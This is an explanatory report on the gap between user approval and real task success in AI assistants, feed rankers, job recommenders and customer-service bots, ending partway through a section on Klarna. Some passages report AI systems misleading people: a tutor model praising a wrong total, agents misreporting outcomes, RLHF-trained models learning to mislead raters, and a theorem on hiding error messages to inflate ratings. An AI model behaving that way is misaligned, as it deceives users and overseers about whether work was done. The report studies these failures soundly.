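# When user and operator satisfaction diverges from task success in deployed AI systems

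## Approval and success: what each measures and how to compare them

Organisations often judge the AI systems they deploy by how people respond to the output, such as whether they rate a chat highly, click a recommendation or accept suggested code. These responses don't always match whether the system did what someone asked of it. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) gives an example from *SimulatorArena* (2025), a collection of 909 conversations between people and language models. In one conversation, the problem was to find the total number of passes when each of 11 players passes to every other player three times. The language model acting as tutor worked out that one player makes 30 passes, then confirmed 165 as the total and added "Well done!" The correct total is 11 times 30, or 330, but the person rated the conversation 10 out of 10.

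The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs an AI system and decides whether it is working well. The *user* is the person the system does the task for. An airline with a booking chatbot is an operator, and its passengers are users. A programmer who uses a coding tool on her own project is both. An *approval signal* is any measure of how people receive the output, such as a rating, a click, an accepted change or a survey answer. *Task success* means the thing someone asked for got done, judged by something other than approval. The clearest evidence is a *verifiable outcome*, meaning a record that shows whether the task was done, such as the state of a database, the result of a software test or the record of a hire.

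Operators rely on approval because it is easy to collect and available immediately. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews, held between April and November 2025, with 20 teams that had deployed agents (language models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps) to real users. Fifteen of the teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known right answers) and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring of the live system, and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the response. In a companion survey, 74% of the 31 practitioners who answered the question had people check the outputs. Some of those people were specialists checking for correctness, which is much closer to measuring success than a thumbs-up is, so the 74% overstates the reliance on approval. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) found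 that people who build products on language models similarly rely on their own intuition, user feedback and expert assessment.

Checking success is often slow or expensive. Coding is easier to check than most work, since a program either passes its tests or doesn't. Pan and colleagues interviewed one team that had built an agent to help clinicians obtain insurance approvals. The team learned of the agent's errors only through their consequences, such as lost money or a delayed approval for a patient. Building a test set for that kind of work took months of collecting and labelling data.

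### The four combinations

Suppose an operator has 200 conversations from a customer-service chatbot, and someone has checked every one against the booking records, which operators can rarely do. The task failed in 80 conversations. Users rated 150 conversations satisfactory, but the task failed in 60 of those.

| | Task succeeded | Task failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfied | 90 | 60 | 150 |
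| User dissatisfied | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

An operator who has only the ratings sees the last column, with 150 satisfied customers and 50 dissatisfied ones. The operator has a reason to read the 50 customers' complaints and separate the failed bookings from the successful ones that still left the customer annoyed. Nothing prompts anyone to review the 150 satisfied customers' bookings, which include 60 failures that look identical to the 90 successes in the approval data.

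The *satisfied-but-failed rate* is the share of cases rated satisfactory in which the task failed. Here it is 60 out of 150, or 40%. It means little unless it is compared with the *base failure rate*, the share of all cases in which the task failed, which is 80 out of 200, also 40%. Since the two rates match, a good rating carries no information about whether the task succeeded. Neither does a bad rating, because the task failed for 20 of the 50 dissatisfied users, which is also 40%.

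If the 60 becomes 30 and the totals stay the same, the satisfied group has 120 successes and 30 failures, and the dissatisfied group has 50 failures and no successes. The satisfied-but-failed rate drops to 20%, half the base rate. This is the lowest rate possible with these totals, because users gave 150 good ratings and only 120 tasks succeeded, so at least 30 good ratings had to go to failed tasks. Whenever good ratings outnumber successes, the satisfied-but-failed rate must be above zero, however well users can tell success from failure.

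The *rater false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that human raters accept as right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses it to study people who have a few minutes to decide whether an answer is correct. If a satisfactory rating counts as acceptance, raters accepted 60 of the 80 wrong outputs in the table, or 75%.

| | 60 satisfied failures | 30 satisfied failures |
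|---|---|---|
| Satisfied-but-failed rate | 60/150 = 40% | 30/150 = 20% |
| Base failure rate | 80/200 = 40% | 80/200 = 40% |
| Failure rate among the dissatisfied | 20/50 = 40% | 50/50 = 100% |
| Rater false positive rate | 60/80 = 75% | 30/80 = 37.5% |

The satisfied-but-failed rate divided by the base failure rate always equals the rater false positive rate divided by the overall share of satisfied users. In the 60-failure case, both ratios are 1 (40/40 and 75/75). In the 30-failure case, both are one half (20/40 and 37.5/75). A ratio of 1 means that people approve of failures as often as they approve of successes.

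The comparison matters because the satisfied-but-failed rate can be low simply because the system rarely fails, even if users approve of failures as often as successes. If a better chatbot fails only 20 times in 200, and users approve of 75% of its successes and 75% of its failures, as in the first case, then 15 of the 150 satisfied users have a failed task. The rate has fallen from 40% to 10%, but the ratings still don't distinguish successes from failures.

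Wen and colleagues asked their raters whether an output was correct, so a rater who accepted a wrong one made a mistake. In a satisfaction survey, people rate their experience, and someone can accurately report a good experience even when the task failed.

### Why approval and success come apart

Often the person can't see the outcome, or sees it but can't judge it, like the person who trusted the tutor's 165. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much seeing the outcome matters. A language model played users of different ages and backgrounds, who asked agents to do things on copies of real websites, such as ordering food or sending an email. In 800 of these runs, the task failed. After the agent reported back, the simulated users believed that 56% of the 800 tasks were done. That fell to 27% after the researchers showed them what had changed on the site.

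The content of the agent's report also made a difference. Li and colleagues looked at website tasks on which an agent scored lower with a simulated user than with the benchmark's original wording, and excluded cases where the user had asked the agent to stop early. The simulated users thought the task was done in 55% of the runs where the agent misreported the outcome, compared with 41% of the others. Real people may be harder or easier to convince, and Li and colleagues warn that simulated ratings cannot replace real ones.

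Approval can also diverge from success because someone has selected or trained the system to win approval. An operator who tries two versions of a chatbot and keeps the better-rated one is selecting for approval on a small scale. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far does not help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal.

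The most direct case is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way to train language models. Developers collect outputs from a model and ask people to judge them, typically by picking the better of two. Having people judge every output produced in training would cost too much, so developers fit a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the human judgements. It scores each output, and a wider gap between two scores predicts a higher chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one. Training then adjusts the language model to produce outputs with higher scores. Correctness affects this process only through the raters' judgements. Wen and colleagues note that establishing true correctness usually takes experts working without a time limit, which is too expensive at the scale of training, and that a reward model reproduces the weaknesses of the hurried judgements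 it learned from.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what happens when those raters see only part of what the system did. G is the true value of a course of action. If raters see everything, and prefer better results with a probability that rises with the difference in G, then enough comparisons determine G up to a constant, which is all a developer needs to find the best behaviour. If raters see only part, they instead compare G_obs, the value they expect given what they saw, and RLHF rewards whatever looks best. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error as G_obs minus G, or zero where that is negative. They prove that when the same events always look the same to the rater, a system that maximises G_obs but falls short of the true optimum must do at least one of two things: make raters overestimate its results by more than they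 would have overestimated the best system's (deceptive inflation), or give up some true value to make a good impression (overjustification).

The paper's example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A user who sees no error may assume there was none, in which case training teaches the assistant to hide errors. In another version, the assistant displays needlessly long logs. The theorem assumes idealised raters and unlimited data, so it shows that an incentive exists but not how often real training produces the behaviour.

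In other cases the user wants something other than the task as the evaluator defined it, and is not misled about the result. One simulated user in Li and colleagues' study, an older person hiring a freelancer, asked the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending anything. The agent stopped before sending the offer. The automatic check required a sent offer and recorded a failure, but the user gave the run 5 out of 5. Stops that the user had asked for account for 11.2% of the 1,230 runs that scored lower than the same task did in its original wording. Simulated users also gave 3 or lower out of 5 to about a quarter of the 646 runs in which the agent met every requirement of the original task.

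Real people and automated checks can disagree widely about whether a task succeeded. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in τ-bench, a test of airline and retail service agents. A program compares the final database with the expected one and marks each conversation as passed or failed. Participants rated 70.6% of the failed conversations as successful and 33% of the passed ones as unsuccessful or only partly successful.

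The 70.6% is best read as an upper limit on how often customers missed a real failure. Some customers probably did misjudge their own case, but the program accepts only an exact match, so it can fail an agent that solved the problem in another acceptable way. Later audits also found faults in the benchmark's tasks and scoring. In addition, a yes-or-no score doesn't distinguish a completed request from a refusal that company policy required. A passenger whom the agent rightly refuses a refund may well call the conversation a failure when the program scores it as a success.

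### When satisfaction is part of the task

For some tasks, success is the same thing as satisfaction. Someone who asks for a joke, or for company after a bad day, has got what they wanted if they feel amused or comforted. The ISO 9241 standard, as worded on W3C's *Usability* page, allows for this by counting both effectiveness and satisfaction as parts of usability. It defines effectiveness as the accuracy and completeness with which people achieve their goals, and satisfaction as the comfort and acceptability of the system. Bodhwani and colleagues similarly say that satisfaction is a valid measure of the experience of using an AI agent, and that an operator deciding whether to release a system should check both satisfaction and task completion, without using either as a substitute for the other.

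Many ordinary requests involve both a task and personal needs. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), another study with simulated users, scored conversations on both. Of the 4,594 conversations that passed the task check and also had a needs score, 43.8% left at least one need partly or wholly unmet. In customer service, conversations with simulated self-doubting customers had the highest average task score of any persona (78.7) and the lowest average needs score (37.1). The agent tended to handle the request but leave the customer worried. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether reassurance was part of the agent's job.

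A gap between approval and success therefore exists only relative to a stated task. The tutoring conversation has such a gap if the task was to find the number of passes. If the task was to spend a pleasant half hour on mathematics, 10 out of 10 might have been the right score.

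## Recommender systems: clicks, stated preferences and outcomes

Recommender systems choose which posts, films, products or jobs to show people. People rarely state a task when they open a social media feed, so the platform, which is the operator here, has to guess what to show from how people behave. The likes, clicks and replies it collects are approval signals. The operator of a job recommender may be able to check whether someone got the job, but a social media company has no record that settles whether it picked the right post.

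### How a feed ranks posts

A platform may want to keep its users entertained, but that goal is too broad to settle which of two posts a particular person should see next, as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out. Platforms therefore calculate a score for every post. The system first gathers candidates, some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere. A model trained on past behaviour then predicts how likely the user is to like each post, reply to it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

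score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Actions that signal displeasure, such as blocking the author, can carry negative weights. The highest-scoring posts go to the top of the feed.

X, formerly Twitter, published the code for its feed in January 2026. According to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026), the system has the same architecture as the company's Grok language model and is designed to increase likes and reduce blocks. X describes a post's final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement. Twitter's older system also scored posts this way. According to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), in April 2023 it predicted ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

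The operator chooses the weights, and they can affect the ranking more than the predictions do. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that the weights published in 2023 counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a recipe and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. With weights of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, the recipe scores 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235. An insult aimed at a politician, with a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, scores 0.04 + 0.54 = 0.58. The insult ranks higher, although the user is much more likely to like the recipe.

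Users could influence Twitter's ranking through negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested in this tweet". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that the formula gave predicted negative feedback a high weight. It also warns that platforms change their weights often, so the factor of 27 may no longer apply.

### Why more engagement can leave the user worse off

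In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that engagement can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare. They compare the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

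Their model splits the user into two decision-makers. An impulsive self reacts to each item, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without deciding anything. If the item doesn't appeal, a reflective self decides whether to stay. Four quantities determine what happens:

- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".
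- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time.

The reflective self wants 1/(1−q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. Once it has had enough, the user still can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self, and that adds p/(1−p) items on average. These extra items have no value to the reflective self and each costs W in lost time. So:

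average session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

average net benefit = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the feed in the first place, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Worthwhile for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
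| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Two of these changes double the session from five items to ten, but one doubles the user's benefit and the other reduces it to zero. A platform that records only session length can't tell which change it has made. If it then makes the feed slightly more moreish still, the user quits. The platform sees engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly leaves.

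Engagement can also rise because the content is less efficient. A long series of instructional videos keeps people watching longer than one short video that answers the question. Similarly, when a bug in Microsoft's Bing search engine made the results worse, people searched more.

Engagement can still be a useful measure. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising it comes close to maximising the user's benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Engagement and benefit also rise together, up to a point, when moreish content is more valuable to the reflective self. But the platform needs to know which kind of content it has, and it can't learn that from behaviour within a session.

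A survey might show whether people stay longer than they want to. The platform could ask them how long they wanted to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. In the last row of the table, for example, the user wanted five items and viewed ten. The platform could also check whether people report better sessions when the sessions are longer. Both checks treat the reflective self's answer as the user's real preference, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume it is.

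### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In the model, engagement and considered preference can diverge. Milli and colleagues tested whether they diverged on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 users in the United States, who installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. As a baseline, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. This chronological feed already reflected the person's choice of accounts.

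Participants saw the two sets of tweets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author was, and how the tweet made them feel. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If they considered a tweet political, they were also asked how partisan it was, whether it expressed hostility towards the side they opposed, and how it changed their view of each side.

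The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much an outcome normally varies. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 SD |
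| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's view of their own out-group | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Across all tweets, people slightly preferred what the engagement ranking chose. The exception was political tweets, where people were less likely to say they wanted the ones it selected. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranking increased time spent on the platform, so a company looking at time alone would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The ranking also increased all four emotions that readers reported, including happiness (+0.12 SD).

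Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored the roughly 20 tweets each person had judged, giving 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. The tweets in this simulated feed expressed less anger, partisanship and hostility than those in the engagement ranking, and made readers happier.

As a side effect, the simulated feed showed fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents, which accounted for nearly all of the drop in partisanship. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The simulated feed also did not differ significantly from the engagement ranking in how it changed people's views of either side. When people choose their own political posts, they apparently filter out attacks on their own side more readily than attacks on the other side.

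This side effect may partly reflect the small pool of tweets. The engagement ranking had selected about half of them, so the pool may have held few civil tweets from the other side. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. The sample also leaned young and Democratic, and participants judged tweets one by one in a survey rather than while reading a feed.

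These results describe Twitter's algorithm in early 2023, which X has since replaced. Epstein and colleagues found a related pattern in feeds they collected from 715 American users in September and October 2024, also before X published its current code. They used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as caring or tradition, and compared them with the values each user professed. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation). The posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts were slightly negatively correlated with users' values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

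Epstein and colleagues also found that likes and reposts matched people's values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 in each party. Replies matched much less well, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. People often reply to object, so a formula that weights replies heavily would send them more of what they object to. That explanation fits the data, but the researchers haven't tested it causally, and only 149 participants supplied the likes, reposts and replies. If it is right, some of the gap comes from the weights an operator puts on different actions, and the operator could reduce it by changing them, without asking users anything.

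### Five alternative rankings over six months

An obvious repair is to ask people how satisfied they are and give the answers more influence over the ranking. The results of a large field experiment make this less straightforward than it sounds. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X on their desktop computers. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the platforms' normal rankings or to one of five alternatives:

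- The first moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- The second did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Democrats and average Republicans would find valuable and engaging.
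- The fifth added news on topics that matched the user's interests, from 95 credible and politically varied sources.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Averaged over the five rankings, it fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap in warmth narrowed by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with a rise of about 0.6 points a year in the United States over the past four decades.

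Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. If X's own ranking had already maximised time on the site, changing it should have reduced that time. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, states that the reason the platforms differed is unknown.

People reported slightly worse experiences. An index of four survey questions about good and bad experiences over the previous two weeks fell by 0.038 SD, mostly because of the ranking that added news (−0.068 SD) and the one that challenged stereotypes (−0.064 SD). An operator choosing among the five rankings by reported experience would have rejected the news ranking, even though it reduced polarisation the most (by 0.044 SD). An operator choosing by time spent would have rejected it on Facebook and perhaps kept it on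 X.

The researchers, not the users, wanted to lower polarisation, so users who reported a worse experience weren't mistaken. Surveys can help when a platform misreads impulse as preference, the problem Kleinberg and colleagues describe. They don't help much with effects that users can't perceive or don't value, such as a small change in how they feel about strangers who vote differently.

The ranking that moved constructive posts up and outrage down reduced polarisation by 0.042 SD, almost as much as adding news did, without a significant fall in reported experience. The experiment therefore doesn't show that better outcomes require a worse user experience. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team had done little user testing of its rankings, and some rankings replaced posts that users may have cared about with posts from accounts they didn't follow. A platform with more time to tune the rankings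 might avoid making users' experience worse.

All of these effects are small, and the evidence that polarisation fell is not conclusive. The polarisation result passed the usual 5% threshold for significance, but with ten main outcomes there was a fair chance that at least one would pass by luck. The result does resemble the 2.1-point reduction in an earlier experiment on X. Only 3,739 of the participants completed the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups. Answers to short weekly survey questions in people's feeds showed no effects. None of the five rankings learned directly from satisfaction surveys, so the experiment tests whether surveys are useful for choosing a ranking, not for training one.

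### Job recommendations and hires

Job recommendations can be compared with a verifiable outcome. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) ran two randomised experiments with France Travail, the French public employment service. They emailed job seekers in one region, and those who took part saw ten vacancies chosen by one of several rankings. The first experiment, in March 2022, had 18,947 participants, and the second, in June 2023, had 30,973.

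One ranking scored each vacancy by how well it fit the person's qualifications and the preferences they gave when registering with France Travail, such as occupation, location, wage and hours. Occupation and skills made up two thirds of the score. Another ranking used a neural network trained on past hires to pick out the jobs a person was most likely to get.

The top jobs in the two rankings were very different. Among transport and logistics vacancies, the job with the best hiring score ranked 2,027th on average by stated criteria, and the job that best fitted the stated criteria ranked 4,403rd by hiring score. The median estimated chance that an application would succeed was 6% for jobs from the hiring ranking and 2% for jobs from the criteria ranking.

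In the first experiment, the criteria ranking came last on every response the researchers measured. A mixed ranking did best on ratings and clicks. It kept the half of a pool of vacancies with the higher hiring scores, then sorted them by stated criteria. Job seekers rated its vacancies 0.24 points higher out of 10 than those from the criteria ranking and clicked on them 0.64 percentage points more often, from a base of about 4.2%. Differences in applications were small and uncertain. The experiment led to only three hires, too few to compare the rankings on hiring.

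Bied and colleagues added new rankings for the second experiment. One predicted which jobs people would apply for. Another, the enriched hiring ranking, predicted hires but also took into account stated criteria and predicted applications. The table compares each with the ranking by stated criteria.

| Ranking | Rating out of 10 | Clicks per 1,000 recommendations | Applications per 1,000 | Hires per 10,000 |
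|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, original neural network | +0.30 | +7.5 | +0.9 | +0.02 |
| Hiring, a different machine-learning method | +0.40 | +10.0 | +2.2 | +1.01 |
| Predicted applications | +0.80 | +12.8 | +3.8 | +0.73 |
| Enriched hiring ranking | +0.64 | +11.7 | +2.9 | 0.00 |
| Mixture of enriched hiring ranking and criteria | +0.58 | +11.4 | +2.2 | +1.06 |

Every alternative got better ratings and more clicks than the criteria ranking, and all but the original hiring ranking also led to clearly more applications. The ranking trained on applications did best on all three measures. Bied and colleagues report that this ranking and the enriched hiring ranking each had about twice the application rate of the criteria ranking.

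The experiment produced too few hires to order the rankings by hiring rate. The criteria group had about 0.4 hires per 10,000 recommendations, and at that rate all 309,730 recommendations in the experiment would have produced about 13 hires. Even at the loose 10% threshold, only the mixture's increase in hires was statistically significant. The experiment provides no evidence that any ranking increased approval while reducing hires, but it was too small to rule that out.

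To get further, Bied and colleagues built a model of what an application reveals. A job seeker applies when the job seems attractive enough to justify the effort and the risk of rejection. That decision doesn't show how much the person stands to gain. Suppose someone is equally likely to apply for two jobs but has a 1% chance of getting the first and a 5% chance of getting the second. A system trained to predict applications would score them equally. In the model, recommending the second job is worth five times as much:

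value of a recommendation = p × [−log(1 − pₐ)]

Here pₐ is the chance that the person applies and p is the chance that they are hired if they apply. When pₐ is small, the term in brackets is almost equal to pₐ, so the value is close to p × pₐ, the chance that the recommendation leads to a hire.

The researchers estimated both probabilities from the second experiment and used them to compare each ranking with the best one possible under the model.

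| Ranking | Estimated chance of applying | Estimated hires per 10,000 recommendations | Share of best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated criteria | 0.25% | 0.32 | 24% |
| Hiring, original neural network | 0.44% | 0.84 | 63% |
| Predicted applications | 0.68% | 1.11 | 83% |
| Enriched hiring ranking | 0.60% | 1.21 | 91% |

By these estimates, the ranking that won the most applications would lead to about 9% fewer hires than the enriched hiring ranking. The gap between the approval signal (applications) and the outcome (hires) is modest, and following the approval signal still works far better than following the stated criteria. The estimated hiring chances come from fewer than 50 hires, so the 9% could easily be wrong. Low application rates help keep the gap small, and Bied and colleagues expect it to be larger where recommendations more strongly influence whether people apply.

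Applying for a job takes effort and risks rejection, so people probably do it less impulsively than liking a post. That may be why this approval signal tracked the outcome fairly well. The experiments also couldn't measure the effect of a system sending thousands of people to the same vacancies, which would lower each applicant's chances.

### Whether stated preferences deserve more trust than behaviour

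Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say. People have little at stake when they answer a survey, they may give the answer they think the researcher wants, and their answers may not predict what they do. On this view, someone who spends an hour reading angry political posts and then tells a survey they don't want them may be embarrassed to admit that they do. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self has the real preferences and work out what follows, without trying to refute the economists' view.

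The French experiments give the objection some support. The criteria people had registered were a poor guide to which jobs they would rate highly, let alone apply for. This may be partly because the agency, which chose the weights, put too much on occupation or too little on pay. But people also rated particular vacancies after seeing them, and the rankings that got higher ratings also tended to get more clicks and applications. The registered criteria and the ratings are both stated preferences, but people's ratings of specific jobs seem to be much more informative than a form they filled in earlier.

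In the Twitter audit, people judged individual tweets, which is the more informative kind of judgement. Its main finding doesn't depend on their answers being right. If the same people spend more time on a feed but say they want its political content less, at least one measure is a poor guide to what is good for them, and an operator can't tell which from engagement data alone.

One way to test whether the surveys capture something real is to see if using them in the ranking brings people back to the platform. Coming back next month is a more considered choice than reading one more post. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts, with experience across seven platforms, agreed that using surveys in this way can bring people back. This is encouraging, but agreement among practitioners is weaker evidence than published experiments, and people also return out of habit.

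Even a sincere and well-considered preference may conflict with other goals. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference on Twitter had the side effect of removing posts from political opponents. They contrast this with earlier research on Facebook, where such ranking reduced how much people saw from their own racial or religious group. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate and not just impulsive. If so, a feed that gave people what they said they wanted would satisfy them and still show them fewer posts from the other side.

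## Customer-service metrics in companies

People usually contact customer service about a definite problem, such as a late parcel or a wrong charge, so unlike a social media feed, there is a stated task to check. A company could check whether each refund or parcel arrived, but it's cheaper to track a few summary numbers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) describes handle time, resolution rate and net promoter score as industry standards. Companies with chatbots also track containment, the share of conversations handled without a human agent.

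| Metric | How a company calculates it | How it can improve while problems stay unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Post-contact satisfaction score | Average rating after a contact, or the share of ratings that are favourable | Customers rate a polite chat before they discover that the refund never came |
| Net promoter score | Percentage of respondents who would recommend the company or the worker, minus the percentage who would not | Customers like a worker who couldn't help them |
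| Average handle time (lower is better) | Total time spent on contacts, divided by the number of contacts | Staff end chats early and customers have to come back |
| First-contact resolution | Share of problems solved in one contact, sometimes estimated from how many customers don't return within a few days | Customers give up, or try again somewhere the company doesn't look |
| Containment | Share of contacts with an automated system that never reach a human | Customers can't find a way to reach a person, and leave |

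To calculate a net promoter score, a company usually asks customers to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend it. It then subtracts the percentage who answer 0 to 6 from the percentage who answer 9 or 10. If 50 of 100 people answer 9 or 10 and 30 answer 0 to 6, the score is 20. If ten of those 30 move from a 6 to a 7, the score rises to 30, although no more people would recommend the company than before.

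Handle time is averaged per contact, not per problem. If a worker fixes a billing error in one 30-minute chat, the handle time is 30 minutes. If the customer instead has three 15-minute chats about the error, the handle time is 15 minutes, even though the customer has spent 45 minutes and may still have the error.

The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba judges whether a problem was solved by checking whether the customer comes back with the same issue within three days. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38% of its customers did. Some of the other 62% may have given up or still be waiting for a refund, but this metric would count their problems as solved.

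### Abandoned chats and missing survey answers

Suppose 1,000 customers use a company's chatbot. It solves the problem for 600, another 250 reach a human, and 150 close the window without an answer. The company then makes the option to speak to a person harder to find, and 100 of the customers who would have used it give up instead.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot solves the problem | 600 | 600 |
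| Customer leaves without an answer | 150 | 250 |
| Customer reaches a human | 250 | 150 |
| Containment | 75% | 85% |
| Problems solved, if humans solve 90% of theirs | 825 | 735 |

Containment rises by ten percentage points while 90 fewer people get help. The company could try to exclude abandoned chats, but a customer who reads a correct answer and closes the window leaves much the same record as one who gives up.

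Satisfaction surveys miss most customers. At Alibaba, customers rated about 15% of chats. The score therefore depends partly on who answers. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 customers are satisfied, and 150 of the 1,000 answer the survey. If 120 of those 150 are satisfied, the score is 80%. If only 60 are, the score is 40%, even though the service is the same. With a score of 80% and no information about the 850 who didn't answer, the true share of satisfied customers could be anywhere from 12% to 97%.

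Comparing scores between two versions of a service is safer than relying on the scores themselves, provided that the same kinds of people respond in both. Ni and colleagues checked part of this condition in their experiment and found that giving staff an AI tool had almost no effect on how likely customers were to leave a rating.

### A customer with wrong information: Moffatt v. Air Canada

Customer-service metrics can look good when customers are satisfied because they have been misinformed. They can also look good when customers know that nobody helped them but the company believes the service is working. A better survey would identify the unhappy customers, but the misinformed ones would still report that they were satisfied.

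*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes a customer misinformed by the airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who needed to travel immediately, or had "already travelled", could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out requests after travel.

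Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for about 1,600 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduced rate on November 17. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a remedy. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 for the difference in fares.

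The decision doesn't mention any rating of the chat, but a survey sent that day would have reached someone who had just received a clear and apparently helpful answer. Counting repeat contacts wouldn't have been much more informative. Moffatt phoned the airline the same day, but to ask how large the discount would be, and there was no evidence that the representative corrected the chatbot's mistake. Moffatt applied for the discount six days after the chat, too late for the contact to count in a three-day window like Alibaba's.

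Air Canada argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal ruled that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline could have found the error by comparing the chatbot's answers with its policy page, without asking any customers.

One case can't show how often this happens. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot's technology, so the case isn't evidence about language models in particular.

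### A satisfied company: Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of a company that was pleased with its AI customer service and later reconsidered. *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* (Briggs, 2024) reported the company's announcement on February 28, 2024, a month after the assistant went live worldwide. Klarna said the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to profit in 2024. OpenAI, which supplied the model, repeats the main figures on a promotional page titled *Klarna*.

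Klarna also made three claims about the quality of the service. Each has a favourable reading, but other things could produce the same number.

| Klarna's claim about the first month | What else could produce it |
|---|---|
| Customer satisfaction on par with human staff | The assistant gets easier requests, or different kinds of customers answer the survey |
| 25% fewer repeat inquiries, which Klarna credits to more accurate resolution | More customers give up or use another channel |
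| Customers resolve their errands in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before | Some of the short chats end without a solution |

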